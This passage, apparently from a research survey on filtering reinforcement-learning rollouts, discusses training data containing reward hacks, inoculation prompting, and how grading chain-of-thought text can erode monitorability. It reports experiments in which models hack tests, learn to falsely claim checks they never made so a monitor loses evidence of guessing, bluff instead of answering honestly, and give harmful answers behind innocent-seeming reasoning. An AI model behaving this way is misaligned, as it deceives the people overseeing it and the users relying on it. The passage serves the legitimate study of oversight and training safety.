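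*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports a counterexample from a supervised experiment in which about half of the training examples contained reward hacking. After a perfect filter removed those examples, the trained model hacked fewer than roughly 5% of 99 held-out tasks, all of which had exploitable grading. Filtering with a monitor that caught only a fifth of the hacks did not keep the rate that low, since about 44% of the remaining examples were hacks. In this setting, the hacks that the filter missed mattered much more than anything hidden in the clean examples.

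Both results can be right, because what a model learns from a behaviour in its training examples evidently depends on whether the prompt asks for that behaviour. In the LessWrong experiment, a model told to pass the tests at any cost wrote every approved example, and the instruction was then removed. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found the reverse effect by adding an instruction. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 base model on programs that hacked their tests, using prompts that asked for hacks, and then tested it without those prompts. With two of the four prompts, the model wrote correct solutions more often than before training, even though every training example was a hack. When half the examples were hacks and half were correct solutions, all four prompts had this effect.

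Ordinary rollout filters sample and train with the same prompt, so the LessWrong result doesn't apply to them directly. In the condition most like theirs, where the prompt was left in place, hacking decreased. The risk is greater for methods that give the model help while it writes and remove it before training. STaR, the early method that filtered rationales by their answers, did this when it supplied the correct answer as a hint and then deleted the hint. The rationales that passed the filter may have taught the model to argue backwards from an answer, but nobody has shown this.

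### Should training put pressure on reasoning text?

Training a model directly on its reasoning text can make the text look better without making the model behave better. For this reason, OpenAI put no direct optimisation pressure on the chains of thought of its two open models, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company wants the text to remain useful for detecting misbehaviour.

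OpenAI has since proposed this as a general practice. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include a rule that automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought. The rule's stated purpose is to prevent models from evading monitors that read the chain of thought.

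Developers have not always followed this rule. OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally had access to chains of thought during the training of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects a loss under enough pressure. The safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, and noted that Anthropic had also graded chains of thought by accident. These incidents suggest that a limited amount of grading does not necessarily make chains of thought useless for monitoring, but they are weaker evidence about a filter deliberately applied to every rollout.

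Taken literally, the rule excludes much of what the previous sections describe. Process reward models and ImpRIF's judge both read the reasoning steps. ProFIL's probe reads activations, but they come from a frozen copy of the model, so the probe also puts pressure on the text.

One argument for such filters is that rewarding answers alone leaves flawed reasoning in place once nearly every answer passes. Rejecting an unjustified step in a proof may also improve the proof, and it doesn't punish the model for revealing a bad intention. But pressure to reason well is hard to separate from pressure to hide things. Suppose four answers pass in a group of eight rollouts for the English bridge report. Two of those four rollouts first admit "I haven't checked the language, so I'll assume it's English", and the other two confidently and falsely claim to have checked. A judge may well mark down the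 admissions and accept the claims. If the trainer then sets the rewards of the two candid rollouts to zero, their advantage becomes −0.58 and that of the confident ones becomes +1.73. The model learns to claim a check that it didn't make, and a monitor loses the evidence that it guessed.

A filter that compares only answers puts no direct pressure on the reasoning text, but it also can't detect shallow reasoning. In RAIF, two rollouts in the same group with equally good answers and correct formatting get the same advantage, whatever their reasoning contains, and all four passing rollouts keep an advantage of +1. RAIF as a whole does put direct pressure on the text, because its behaviour cloning trains the model to reproduce an expert's reasoning word for word. That pressure doesn't depend on a grader's verdict about what the model itself wrote.

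Indirect pressure remains under any reward, since the optimiser reinforces whatever reasoning tends to come before a rewarded answer. This pressure can also affect honesty. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to say whether a statement follows from given rules. Saying that it follows earned a reward $b$, even without a valid proof. Saying that it doesn't earned $r$, but only if a program accepted the model's justification, which happened with probability $p$ at the start. When a statement doesn't follow, claiming that it does is a bluff, which earns more reward on average if $b > pr$. No run that started with $pr/b$ above 1 ended with honesty collapsed. At a ratio of 0.92, a 3-billion-parameter model's rate of honest verdicts on statements that don't follow fell to between 4% and 15%, and was at most 47% after 160 steps. On an easier version of the task, a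 probe fitted before training could still recover the correct verdict from the activations of a model whose honesty had collapsed.

Training a model only on answers can also change its reasoning. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Chua and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on subtly harmful medical advice with its reasoning switched off. When they switched reasoning back on, the model still gave harmful answers, often after reasoning that read like an innocent justification. The effect was much weaker in an 8-billion-parameter model, so experiments at the scale of most filter studies could miss it.

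An answer-only filter puts less pressure on the reasoning text than a filter that judges the reasoning, but it still puts some. It also makes later evaluation more reliable. If no judge read the reasoning during training, the model has not been optimised to satisfy a judge that reads it afterwards.
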